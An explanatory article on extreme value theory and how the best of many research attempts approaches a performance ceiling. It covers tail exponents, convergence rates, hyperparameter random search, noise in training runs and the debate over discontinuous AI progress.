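# Bounded improvement sizes and the convergence of the best research result to a ceiling

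## What does it mean for research results to have a ceiling?

Much research proceeds by trying many designs, measuring how well each one performs, and keeping the best. A simple statistical model treats each attempt as a draw, meaning a random number from some probability distribution, and the state of the art as the best draw so far. The distribution may have a ceiling, a finite value that no draw can exceed. For instance, a program that answers test questions cannot get more than 100% of them right. When there is a ceiling, the best draw approaches a fixed value as people keep trying, whereas without one it keeps rising, though perhaps very slowly.

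Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest of many random numbers. Engineers use it to decide how big a wave a breakwater must withstand, and economists have applied it to research. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each idea as a recipe whose productivity is an independent draw, and assumes, as Samuel Kortum did in an earlier growth model, that the economy uses only the best recipe it has found. Most recipes are bad. Jones cites a remark by the economist George Akerlof that most possible combinations are "like chicken ice cream". The bad recipes don't matter in this model because the economy needs only one good one.

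### The best of n draws

Write F(x) for the chance that a single draw comes out at x or lower. The best of n draws is at most x exactly when every one of the n draws is at most x. If the draws are independent, their chances multiply:

P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of beating some target, so that F is 0.99 at the target. A lab that makes 100 attempts will fall short on all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of beating the target at least once. With 500 attempts, that chance is above 99%.

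The formula also shows why the best draw must approach the ceiling. Each draw has some positive probability p of landing in any given interval just below the ceiling, however narrow, because otherwise the ceiling would be lower. The probability that all n draws miss the interval is (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. It falls more slowly when the distribution puts less probability near the ceiling.

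The simplest case is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where every value in the range is equally likely and the ceiling is 1. Here F(x) = x, so the chance that the best of n is at most x is x^n. The probability density of the best draw is the derivative of that, n·x^(n−1), and averaging x over this density gives

expected best of n = n/(n + 1).

Marking n random draws on a line from 0 to 1 divides it into n + 1 pieces, all with the same average length. The last piece is the gap between the best draw and the ceiling, so the gap averages 1/(n + 1). The best of nine draws is therefore 0.9 on average, and ninety more draws raise that average by only 0.09, to 0.99.

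The fraction n/(n + 1) applies well beyond this example. Hansen (2020), in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions*, derives it as the average of F(best) for any continuous distribution. The best of 99 draws is therefore, on average, at the 99th percentile of the distribution they came from. How much performance improves at higher percentiles depends on the distribution. The 99.9th percentile may be barely better than the 99th if there is a low ceiling, or ten times better if there is none.

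A record is a draw that beats every earlier draw. After n draws, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being a record. Jones gives the example of the weather in Palo Alto. If daily temperatures were independent draws from one distribution, the chance that today is the hottest of K days would be 1/K. This chance doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so a ceiling affects the size of records but not how often they occur.

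### Three kinds of tail

When n is large, the best draw depends only on the tail, the part of the distribution that holds its best results. There are endless possible distributions, but their tails behave in far fewer ways.

Leonard Tippett worked for the British cotton industry, trying to make thread stronger, and noticed that a thread's strength depends on its weakest fibres. He and the statistician Ronald Fisher then studied the extremes of large samples in general. Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting forms of the frequency distribution of the largest or smallest member*, found that the distribution of the best of many draws can settle into only three shapes, once it is shifted and rescaled so that it neither runs off to infinity nor collapses to a point. In 1943 Boris Gnedenko worked out which distributions lead to which shape. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for the best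 of many draws roughly what the central limit theorem does for their average. It is a little weaker, because for some distributions the rescaled best never settles into a stable shape. Jones gives an example with a tail so heavy that a stable pattern appears only after taking the logarithm of the best draw.

Each formula below gives the chance that the best draw, after rescaling, is y or lower.

**Weibull domain.** These distributions have a ceiling, and the tail approaches it as a power of the distance. The chance that a draw lands within a distance g of the ceiling is about C·g^α, where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. The uniform distribution belongs here, with α = 1. The limiting shape is

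exp(−|y|^α) for y below 0, with the ceiling at y = 0.

Sprinting is an everyday example. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, took 25,244 fast times by 5,618 male athletes, converted them to speeds and estimated where the distribution of speeds ends. Their estimate corresponds to a time of 9.56 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The more cautious 95% bound is 9.49 seconds. For women they put the limit at 10.34 seconds, against a record of 10.49, so there is more room left. (For times and error rates, where lower is better, the ceiling is a floor. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed.)

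**Gumbel domain.** These distributions have thin tails, which fall away faster than any power law. The normal and exponential distributions are the familiar members. The limiting shape is

exp(−e^(−y)) for any y.

If heights in a crowd follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 100 people is typically about 16 cm above average, the tallest of 10,000 about 26 cm and the tallest of a million about 33 cm. The record keeps rising, but each hundredfold increase in the crowd adds less than the one before. Human height presumably has a maximum and the normal curve doesn't, so the curve can only be an approximation at extreme heights. A few distributions in the Gumbel domain also have a ceiling, with a tail that thins out near it faster than any power of the distance to it.

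**Fréchet domain.** These distributions have heavy tails and no ceiling. The chance that a draw exceeds a large value x falls only as a power, x^(−β). The limiting shape is

exp(−y^(−β)) for y above 0.

Rainfall seems to behave this way. A place with a long history of moderate storms can still get one far larger than any of them. *Battle of extreme value distributions* (2013) surveyed the wettest day of each year at 15,137 sites around the world and found that the Fréchet distribution generally fit the data better than the Gumbel distribution.

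The extreme value index ξ covers all three cases. It equals −1/α in the Weibull domain, zero in the Gumbel domain and 1/β in the Fréchet domain. Einmahl and He estimate that ξ is about −0.20 for male sprinters, which makes α about 5. Near the limit, halving the gap to the top speed therefore makes a run about 2^5, or 32, times rarer.

One way to compare the domains numerically is by the typical value of the maximum, which is the level that about one draw in n exceeds (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026, *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*). The table uses one distribution from each domain. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails (β = 1).

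| Distribution of one draw | Domain | Typical best of 100 | Typical best of 10,000 | Typical best of 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Weibull | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Gumbel | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Cauchy | Fréchet | 32 | 3,183 | 318,310 |

### Why the tail matters: discontinuities

A ceiling matters in practice because it limits how far one attempt can get ahead of the rest. Suppose results are drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the best so far is 0.99. Nobody can improve on it by more than 0.01, however lucky or clever they are. With a distribution like the Cauchy, one lucky attempt can land far ahead of everything before it.

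Such a leap is called a discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. The measure comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

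Leaps of this kind have happened. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts looked at 38 trends and found at least one moderate or large discontinuity in 20 of them. Ten events produced a large discontinuity that clearly broke with the earlier trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in general.

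AI Impacts collected the cases because people disagree about whether AI will make such a leap, and because the answer affects which precautions are worth taking now. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects no leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* includes a passage in which he predicts that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is AI with roughly human-level general abilities) says that no argument so far gives good reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests. The group still considers the question open.

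A ceiling on results does not by definition limit the size of improvements, because size is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, and progress near a ceiling is slow. If a field has been gaining 0.0001 a year, a gain of 0.001 counts as ten years.

### Levels and steps

It also matters whether each draw is a level or a step. A level draw is the performance of a whole design that a team builds from scratch. Jones's recipes are level draws. A step draw is the gain from one change to the current best design, such as the extra accuracy a team gets by adjusting how it trains an existing model.

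A ceiling on level draws caps everything. The best design can never pass it, and no improvement can be larger than the remaining gap. A ceiling on step draws is much weaker. Suppose each successful change adds somewhere between 0 and 1 point, with every value in between equally likely. No change will ever add more than one point. But the average change adds half a point, so a thousand of them add about 500, and another thousand add 500 more. The steps have a ceiling and the level has none. (If the gains themselves shrink fast enough, the level may still stop rising. When each gain is half the previous one, the total never reaches twice the first gain.)

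A ceiling on the size of each improvement rules out a big jump from any one change, but it doesn't limit how far or how fast results can improve overall. A hundred small improvements in a month could transform a field.

The two kinds of draw also need different mathematics. F(x)^n applies to the best of many level draws, or to the largest of many step draws. It does not apply to the level reached by adding up steps, because each level includes all the steps before it. Pruszczyk and Schehr study such sums as random walks, whose steps can go down as well as up. They show that positions in a walk stay strongly correlated even when they are far apart, and that the three limiting shapes do not describe the walk's highest point.

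### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that results are independent. Real research groups read one another's papers and copy what works, so their results tend to rise and fall together. The theorem still applies when this dependence is mild. Suppose each attempt resembles only the ten or so nearest to it in time. Pruszczyk and Schehr cut such a series into blocks and keep the best result from each. A thousand attempts then become a hundred block winners, which are nearly independent, so the theorem applies to them. The best of these winners is also the best result overall. However, research groups explore less with a thousand similar attempts than they would with a thousand independent ones.

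The second assumption is that the pool is fixed. A pool is the set of possible results that one approach can yield, with its own distribution, and the formula F(x)^n uses the same F for every draw. Einmahl and He give 9.56 seconds as the limit for the 100 metres "under the current conditions". Different shoes, a faster track or a new drug would change the distribution of times, and the old estimate would no longer apply. Similarly, when somebody finds a new research approach, later draws come from a new pool, and the old pool's ceiling does not limit them.

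## How fast does the best draw approach the ceiling?

Within one fixed pool, the speed of approach depends far more on the tail exponent α than on anything else about the distribution.

### The condition for the Weibull domain

For a single draw, let the gap mean its own distance from the ceiling. The rule that P(gap ≤ g) is about C·g^α slightly simplifies the condition for the Weibull domain. The exact condition compares two strips below the ceiling, one of width g and one of width t·g, and requires that for every positive t

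P(gap ≤ t·g) / P(gap ≤ g) → t^α as g → 0.

If α = 2, for example, halving the width of a very narrow strip quarters its probability. This version also allows tails in which C drifts slowly as g shrinks, such as logarithmically. The standard example is the beta distribution, which *Extremes of Aggregated Dirichlet Risks* (2014) also uses. It takes values between 0 and 1 and has a density proportional to x^(a−1)·(1−x)^(b−1). Its tail exponent is b for any a.

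In 1936 Richard von Mises published a version that is easier to check. If f is the probability density of one draw and F(x) is again the chance that a draw comes out at x or lower, his condition is

(ceiling − x)·f(x) / (1 − F(x)) → α as x approaches the ceiling.

The numerator is the probability that would lie between x and the ceiling if the density stayed constant from x upward, which is the area of a rectangle. The denominator is the actual probability in that range. If the density is flat, the two are equal and α = 1. If it falls to zero in a straight line, the actual probability is the area of a triangle half the size of the rectangle, so α = 2. If it rises towards the ceiling, the actual probability is larger than the rectangle's area, so α is below 1.

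The exponent α doesn't have to be a whole number. Suppose someone throws darts evenly over a round board and scores each dart by how far to the right it lands. Near the right edge, the board's height is proportional to the square root of the distance left to that edge. The rectangle is then one and a half times the real area, so α = 3/2. Pruszczyk and Schehr use the same distribution to illustrate a bounded tail.

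Any distribution that meets von Mises's condition is in the Weibull domain, but the converse can fail. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) quotes a theorem from a textbook by Sidney Resnick that guarantees the converse only for densities that never rise near the ceiling. A density that oscillates around a constant level, faster and faster toward the ceiling, can fail the condition and still have α = 1, because the oscillations average out within each strip.

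### The gap after n draws

The best of n draws is more than g below the ceiling only if all n draws are. So, near the ceiling,

P(gap after n draws > g) = (1 − C·g^α)^n.

To see what happens for large n, it helps to measure the gap in a unit that shrinks as n grows. A natural unit is the distance within which one draw in n lands. Setting C·g^α = 1/n gives a distance of (Cn)^(−1/α). If the gap is y of these units, then C·g^α = y^α/n. Since (1 − a/n)^n approaches e^(−a) for any fixed a,

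P(gap after n draws > y·(Cn)^(−1/α)) → exp(−y^α).

This is the Weibull limiting shape, with y now counting downwards from the ceiling.

The mean follows from a general rule: the average of a positive random number is the area under the curve P(number > g). *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) applies the same rule to random search, where a program tries settings at random and keeps the best. Here it gives

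mean gap ≈ ∫ exp(−C·n·g^α) dg, for g from 0 to infinity.

Substituting u = C·n·g^α turns the integral into

(Cn)^(−1/α) · (1/α) · ∫ u^(1/α − 1)·e^(−u) du, for u from 0 to infinity.

The remaining integral is the definition of Γ(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Since (1/α)·Γ(1/α) = Γ(1 + 1/α), the result is

**mean gap ≈ Γ(1 + 1/α) · (Cn)^(−1/α).**

The gamma factor lies between 0.88 and 1 whenever α is at least 1, so it has little effect on the result. For the uniform distribution, C and α are both 1 and the formula gives 1/n, very close to the exact answer of 1/(n + 1).

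The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α), so halving it takes 2^α times as many draws. In the table, C = 1, so a single draw has a gap between 0 and 1, and P(gap ≤ g) = g^α exactly.

| α | Mean gap after 100 draws | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 | Factor of draws needed to halve the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10^−8 | 2 × 10^−12 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 2 |
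| 2 | 0.089 | 0.0089 | 0.00089 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.058 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1,024 |

The constant C appears only as a multiplier of n, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the number of draws. For example, consider two beta distributions with α = 2. The first has a = 2, an average draw of 0.5 and C = 3, and the second has a = 8, an average draw of 0.8 and C = 36. After 100 draws, the average gap between the best draw and the ceiling is about 0.05 for the first and 0.015 for the second. The first needs twelve times as many draws to reach the same gap as the second, but halving the gap takes four times as many draws from either.

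Choosing differently among the draws also does little to change the rate. *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities* (Kim, Grebennikova and Perchet, 2026) studies a gambler who sees n offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. For the distributions in the table, it shows that the gambler's best strategy leaves an average gap of (1 + 1/α)^(1/α) · n^(−1/α). The gap for someone who can look back over all n offers, as a research group usually can, shrinks with the same power of n, and with uniform draws it is half as large.

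A simplified language model gives an example of the fast case, α = 1/2. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a model that produces k numerical answers to a question, from which a judge picks the best. The answers are normally distributed, and the error is the squared distance from the correct value. With a perfect judge, the error falls as 1/k². The gap formula gives the same result. The chance of an answer within distance r of the correct value is about 2r times the density there, and a squared error of g means r = √g, so the chance grows as g^(1/2). Setting α = 1/2 and C to twice the density also reproduces their constant. When they tested small real language models on school mathematics problems with a nearly ideal judge, the error again fell roughly as a power of k, but with a different exponent.

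A judge that makes mistakes is a bigger problem. In the simplified model, if the judge is bad enough, the error rises again once k passes some optimal value, because a larger sample gives the judge more chances to pick an answer that only looks good.

Noise in the scores causes similar trouble. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) analyses a search that accepts a new candidate only if its average measured score beats the current one by a margin that shrinks over time, and proves that the search still converges to the optimum. It also cites an earlier result that the Weibull limit holds when the measurement error is negligible beside the remaining search error. That condition gets harder to meet as the search goes on and the remaining error shrinks. Averaging m independent measurements reduces noise only by a factor of √m, so when the remaining error is ten times smaller, each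 candidate needs about a hundred times as many measurements.

### Why a large exponent hides the ceiling

In the last row of the table, the ceiling is 1, but the best of a million draws is only about 0.76. Getting within 0.01 of the ceiling would take more than 10^19 draws. No research field will make that many attempts, so the ceiling makes no practical difference.

The ceiling would also be hard to detect from a few thousand noisy results, because gains shrink at a similar rate when there is no ceiling. With α = 10, each tenfold increase in draws cuts the gap to the ceiling by about 21%, so each one adds about 21% less to the best result than the one before. Under a normal distribution, which has no ceiling, going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 adds about 18% less than going from 100 to 1,000, and the next tenfold increase adds about 13% less again.

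There is a mathematical reason for the resemblance. Consider a distribution with

P(draw > x) = (1 − x/α)^α,

which has its ceiling at x = α. As α grows, the ceiling moves away and the right-hand side approaches e^(−x), the tail of an exponential distribution. At α = 10 the chance of exceeding 1 is already 35%, against 37% for the exponential. The difference only becomes large high up in the tail. A draw above 5 is about seven times rarer in the distribution with the ceiling, but both chances are below 1%, so it takes a lot of data to see.

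Ordinary distributions can have exponents this large. For random search over d adjustable settings, *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* proves that, under some conditions on the function, the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant times n^(−2/d). This rate corresponds to α = d/2, so twenty settings give α = 10.

A large exponent also makes the gap vary less from luck, relative to its average size. For the beta distribution, *Extreme value statistics and return intervals in long-range correlated uniform deviates* (2009) gives the spread of the best draw as shrinking like n^(−1/α), the same rate as the gap itself. The ratio of the spread to the mean gap therefore approaches a constant that depends on α. The standard deviation of the gap is as large as its mean when α = 1, but only 12% of the mean when α = 10. Two labs that each made a million independent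 draws from the α = 10 pool would typically finish with gaps between about 0.21 and 0.27.

### From one record to the next

The gap formula averages over all histories with the same number of draws. We can also follow the gap from one record to the next.

Suppose the best draw so far leaves a gap of g. The next draw is a record if it lands within g of the ceiling, which has probability C·g^α. Given that it is a record, the chance that the new gap is at most a fraction r of the old one is

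C·(r·g)^α / (C·g^α) = r^α.

Both C and g cancel, so the fraction of the gap that survives has the same distribution at every record, however close the ceiling is. Its average is the area under 1 − r^α between 0 and 1:

**average surviving fraction = α/(α + 1).**

With uniform draws, a new record removes half the remaining gap on average, because it is equally likely to land anywhere between the old record and the ceiling. With α = 5, a record removes a sixth of the gap on average, and with α = 10, an eleventh.

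The same law appears in evolutionary biology. *Evolution and extinction dynamics in rugged fitness landscapes* models the fitness of each new variant as a uniform draw f between 0 and 1, and shows that −ln(1 − f) rises at each record by an independent random step that averages 1. The result extends to other exponents by rescaling. When C = 1, −α·ln(gap) for a single draw follows an exponential distribution. *Evolutionary trajectories in rugged fitness landscapes* notes that, for exponential draws, the differences between successive records are independent and average 1. Each record therefore lowers the logarithm of the gap by 1/α on average.

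The average gap is therefore much larger than the typical one. With uniform draws, the gap after ten records averages 1/1,024, as repeated halving would suggest, but in half of all histories it is below about 1/16,000. A minority of histories, in which several records were only tiny improvements, pull the average up.

Records also take longer to find as the gap shrinks. At gap g, the next record takes 1/(C·g^α) draws on average. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) proves that in random search, the number of draws needed to reach the i-th record grows like e^i, so reaching each record takes about 2.7 times as many total draws as reaching the one before.

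The two results together give the gap formula again. After n draws there have been about ln n records, and each typically multiplies the gap by e^(−1/α), so together they multiply it by about n^(−1/α). A million draws produce only about 14 records on average. When α = 10, each record typically removes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so about a quarter of the original gap is left after 14 records.

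### Ceilings in the Gumbel domain

The simplest distribution that has a ceiling but lies in the Gumbel domain has the tail

P(draw > x) = exp(−1/(ceiling − x)).

About one draw in 22,000 lands within 0.1 of this ceiling, and about one in 485 million lands within 0.05. Halving the distance from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore makes such draws about 22,000 times rarer, and halving it again makes them about 485 million times rarer still. In the α = 10 distribution, each halving makes them 1,024 times rarer.

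At a distance g from the ceiling, von Mises's ratio equals 1/g, which grows without limit as g shrinks. The tail behaves like a power law with exponent α = 10 at a gap of 0.1 and α = 100 at a gap of 0.01, so no single exponent describes it.

The typical gap after n draws is again the distance within which one draw in n lands. Solving e^(−1/g) = 1/n gives

typical gap = 1/ln n.

The typical gap is 0.22 after 100 draws, 0.11 after 10,000 and 0.07 after a million. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of draws. A field that has made 10,000 attempts would need 100 million to halve its gap, and then 10^16 to halve it again. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013) covers the more general tail exp(−gap^(−β)), where the typical gap is (ln n)^(−1/β).

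A distribution that converges more slowly in the long run can still have a smaller gap today. After a million draws, the gap is 0.07 for this distribution and 0.24 for the power law with α = 10 and C = 1. The power law's gap becomes smaller than this distribution's only after roughly 10^15 draws.

The limiting shape here is the Gumbel one, even though that shape has no upper end. To see why, write the gap after n draws as 1/(ln n + y). The chance that a single draw has a smaller gap than this is e^(−y)/n, so

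P(best draw is no closer than this) = (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−y)).

The typical best of n draws is 1/ln n below the ceiling, and the best draw varies by about 1/(ln n)² from one set of n draws to another. The gap is therefore ln n times the variation, or about 14 times after a million draws. This ratio grows without bound as n increases, so the limiting distribution of the best draw, measured in units of the variation, has no ceiling. In the Weibull domain, the gap and the variation shrink at the same rate, so the limiting distribution still has a ceiling.

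Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) state in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* that the limiting distribution is Gumbel whenever the density falls to zero at the ceiling as exp(−1/gap^ν) for some positive ν. A distribution with a finite ceiling therefore need not belong to the Weibull domain.

In the Weibull domain, each record removes the same share of the gap on average, but for the tail exp(−1/gap) that share shrinks as the ceiling gets closer. For this tail, 1/gap follows an exponential distribution exactly, so each record raises it by 1 on average. A typical record therefore reduces a gap of 0.1 to about 1/11, a 9% reduction, and a gap of 0.01 to about 1/101, a 1% reduction.

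Such tails may matter in practice. Fraga Alves and Neves cite a 2008 study of ultimate athletics records in which John Einmahl and Jan Magnus gave no limit for several events because the estimated extreme value index was close to zero. Fraga Alves and Neves's method is meant to estimate a finite ceiling in cases like these.

Draws can reach some ceilings exactly. On a test with a fixed number of questions, some fraction p of designs may get every answer right. The chance that none of n draws has done so is (1 − p)^n, which for p = 1% is below 1% after 500 draws. Once a draw gets every answer right, the gap is zero and stays there. Such a distribution belongs to none of the three domains, because no rescaling gives the distribution of its best draw a stable shape.

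## What sets the shape of the tail near the ceiling in machine learning?

Training a neural network involves settings, called hyperparameters, that the training process does not adjust itself. Examples are the learning rate, which controls how far each correction changes the network, and the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each correction. A common way to choose hyperparameters is random search, which tries values drawn at random from ranges the researchers allow. Each training run is then a level draw, and the pool is everything that one training recipe can produce within those ranges. In this case the tail exponent comes from simple geometry.

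### The quadratic bowl

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, work out the shape of the tail for random search. They score a network by its loss, which is lower when the network makes better predictions, so the ceiling corresponds to the lowest loss that any hyperparameter setting gives. A setting's gap is its loss minus this lowest loss.

If the loss varies smoothly, its slope is zero at the best setting, because otherwise a small step in some direction would lower it further. Close to the best setting, the gap therefore depends on the curvature. For one hyperparameter x with best value x*,

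gap ≈ ½·k·(x − x*)²,

where k is the curvature. The gap is at most g when x lies within √(2g/k) of x*.

With d hyperparameters, the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl, and the settings with a gap of at most g fill an ellipsoid. Each of its d widths is proportional to √g, so its volume is proportional to (√g)^d, which is g^(d/2). Random search samples almost evenly over such a small region, so the chance of landing in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume:

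P(gap ≤ g) ≈ C·g^(d/2), and therefore **α = d/2**.

The convergence rate in *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* corresponds to the same exponent.

For example, suppose settings are sampled evenly across a round bowl whose rim has a gap of 1. A setting has a gap below 0.01 only if it lands within a tenth of the radius from the centre. That region is a hundredth of the area of a flat disc (d = 2), but only a ten-billionth of the volume in ten dimensions.

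| Hyperparameters that matter (d) | α | Share of settings with a gap below 0.01 | Draws needed for a mean gap of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 7,900 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 6.5 billion |

The width of the search ranges affects only C, not the exponent, as long as the ranges contain the best setting. If a team doubles the range of every hyperparameter, the same ellipsoid's share of the space shrinks by a factor of 2^d, so the team needs 2^d times as many draws to reach the same gap.

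Spacing the settings on a regular grid doesn't improve the exponent either. *Feedback Descent* (2025) shows that on a quadratic peak, the number of grid points needed to guarantee a gap of g also grows as (1/g)^(d/2). This result applies to searches that use only the value at each point. A search that also uses the uphill direction can do much better.

The rule α = d/2 depends on the loss being quadratic. If the loss rises as the distance to the power p in every direction, each width of the region is proportional to g^(1/p), and α = d/p. A loss with a very flat minimum, such as p = 4, is therefore easier to search. The best setting may also lie at the edge of the allowed range. For example, if longer training always helps, the best length is the longest one allowed, and the loss can rise linearly as training gets shorter. That hyperparameter then adds 1 to α instead of 1/2.

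Some hyperparameters are choices between a few options, such as whether to include a particular layer. Each option has its own bowl. If several options share the same lowest loss, their volumes add up, which raises C without changing α.

### How many hyperparameters matter?

The d in this formula is the number of directions in which the loss curves, and it can be much smaller than the number of hyperparameters. A hyperparameter that has no effect near the best setting does not add to d, and two hyperparameters would count as one if the loss depended only on their ratio. Lourie and colleagues call d the effective number of hyperparameters.

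They tested the theory on three networks. Llama 33M is a small language model that they trained on web text. DeBERTaV3 is an existing language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. ResNet18 classifies photographs. They made 1,024 training runs of each network with random hyperparameters, varying six for Llama, five for DeBERTaV3 and eight for ResNet18. The ranges were wide. Llama's highest learning rate, for example, was 10,000 times its lowest.

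The theory describes only settings near the best one, but that region is large enough for the theory to be useful. After allowing for noise between runs, the predicted curve fit the best 44% of random settings for Llama, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. Even for ResNet18, the best of three random runs falls in that region about 71% of the time. Lourie and colleagues chose the cut-offs by eye, so the percentages are approximate.

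They also tried to predict the course of a search from its beginning. For each network, they took a random 48 of the 1,024 runs, fitted the curve, and estimated how the best score would improve with more runs. Their central estimates had much the same errors as those from a method that assumes nothing about the tail, since both relied on the same 48 runs. But their confidence bands remained informative beyond 48 runs, while the other method's stopped being informative after 8.

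A further comparison used identical search ranges for three image classifiers from different periods: AlexNet, ResNet18 and ConvNext Tiny. With seven hyperparameters varied, the estimate of d was 2 for all three networks. For DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa, with five hyperparameters varied, the estimate was 1. The exponents are therefore α = 1 for the image classifiers and α = 1/2 for the DeBERTa models, at the fast end of the range.

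The effective number of hyperparameters, d, also seems to fall as networks grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied seven hyperparameters in language models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters (their adjustable numbers). Their estimates of d fell from about 2 for the smallest models to 1 for the largest. The share of random settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They constrained the fitted d to be at least 1, so the true value for large models could be lower. They also had only 64 runs at the largest size.

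For small models, the gap left by a short search can be large enough to hide other patterns. When the researchers kept the best of only 4 random settings at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 settings at each size, they got an accurate power law.

The bowl doesn't always cover so much of the search space. The same researchers compared two ways of arranging the layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models. At 134 million parameters, the theory fit the best half of random settings for the modern arrangement, but only the best tenth for an older one. Many settings of the older arrangement clustered at a second, worse loss, which someone who had made only a few runs could easily have mistaken for the limit.

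A low d may also fail to hold all the way to the floor. Suppose

gap = x² + y²/1,000,000,

with x and y each between −1 and 1. The second hyperparameter never changes the loss by more than a millionth, so until the gap is about that small, the pool behaves as if d = 1. Only about one draw in a thousand gets that far. At smaller gaps both hyperparameters matter, and d = 2. An estimate from 1,000 runs therefore describes the gaps that 1,000 runs can reach, and the exponent may be higher closer to the floor. In practice, noise usually hides differences this small.

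### What noise does to a ceiling

Two training runs with the same hyperparameters give slightly different scores, because each network starts from random values and sees its examples in a random order. To measure this, Lourie, He and Cho picked eight ResNet18 settings, ranging from very good to the worst, and retrained each one 128 times. The scores closely followed a normal distribution at every setting except the worst. Among the better settings, the standard deviation of the error rate was about 0.12 percentage points, with little sign that it varied between settings.

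A setting's true score is its average score over many retrainings. True scores have a floor, but normally distributed noise is unbounded, so observed scores have no floor. With enough runs, the best observed score will be better than the best true score.

Noise can quickly produce a score below the floor. This happens when a run's favourable noise is larger than the gap between its true error rate and the floor. When α = 1, the chance of this is about 0.4·C·s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and 0.4 is the average of a standard normal variable with negative values counted as zero. Suppose true error rates are spread evenly from 30% to 40%, so that C is 0.1 per percentage point, and s is 0.12 points. The chance is then about 0.005, so roughly one run in 200 scores below 30%, a level that no setting achieves on average.

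After 1,000 runs in this example, the best setting tried has a true error rate of about 30.01%, but the best observed score is typically about 29.88%. After a million runs, the best observed score is about 29.59%, and it would keep falling with more runs. A chart of the best score so far would show steady improvement past the floor, even though no setting's true error rate is below it.

The winning run also usually doesn't come from the best setting. In this example, a setting that scored 29.88% has a true error rate of about 30.06% on average, so its score will probably get worse if the team trains it again.

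This problem appears sooner in pools that are easy to search, because more of their runs land close enough to the floor for noise to push their scores below it. With α = 2 and the same range of error rates, only about one run in 14,000 would score below the floor.

Normal noise also puts the observed scores in the Gumbel domain, even though the true scores belong to the Weibull domain. This is because the noise determines the tail beyond the floor, and normal noise has a thin tail. Lourie and colleagues (2026) describe the noisy case as a heavy-tail regime, but a heavy tail would require noise with a power-law tail. Real noise can't be exactly normal, since an error rate can't fall below zero, but that limit makes little difference when the best networks still have error rates near 30%.

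Researchers can still estimate the floor of the true scores. Lourie, He and Cho fit their data with the distribution of a draw from the bowl plus a normal error. Its four parameters are the floor, the spread of losses above it, the effective number of hyperparameters and the size of the noise. This estimate of the floor uses the shape of the whole tail, so a single lucky run affects it less than it affects the best observed score.

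A lucky training run may produce a network that really is a little better than most networks with the same settings, and someone who needs only one network can keep it. But the luck doesn't carry over to the next run, so a team that adopts a new setting because of one lucky score may have gained nothing. AI agents that run their own experiments can make the same mistake.

### Choosing between kinds of model

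So far, each search has tuned one network. In practice, people often have to choose a kind of model as well. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, study software that makes both choices automatically for data in tables. Each kind of model is a separate pool with its own ceiling, and the pool with the best average doesn't always have the highest ceiling. In one of their examples, LightGBM eventually overtakes CatBoost if the software spends long enough tuning it. (Both combine the predictions of many decision trees.)

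The software has to decide which pool to draw from next. Statisticians call this a max K-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces K slot machines and cares only about the largest payout. Many earlier methods assumed that payouts had heavy tails, so that one rare draw could be far better than all the others. Rezaei Balef and colleagues checked this assumption on four collections of machine learning tasks. For three collections, they ran 200-step searches with 32 repetitions, and for the fourth, 250-step searches with 30 repetitions. They found no heavy tails among the good scores. The scores were bounded and left-skewed, meaning that most were near the best, with a long tail of poor scores below.

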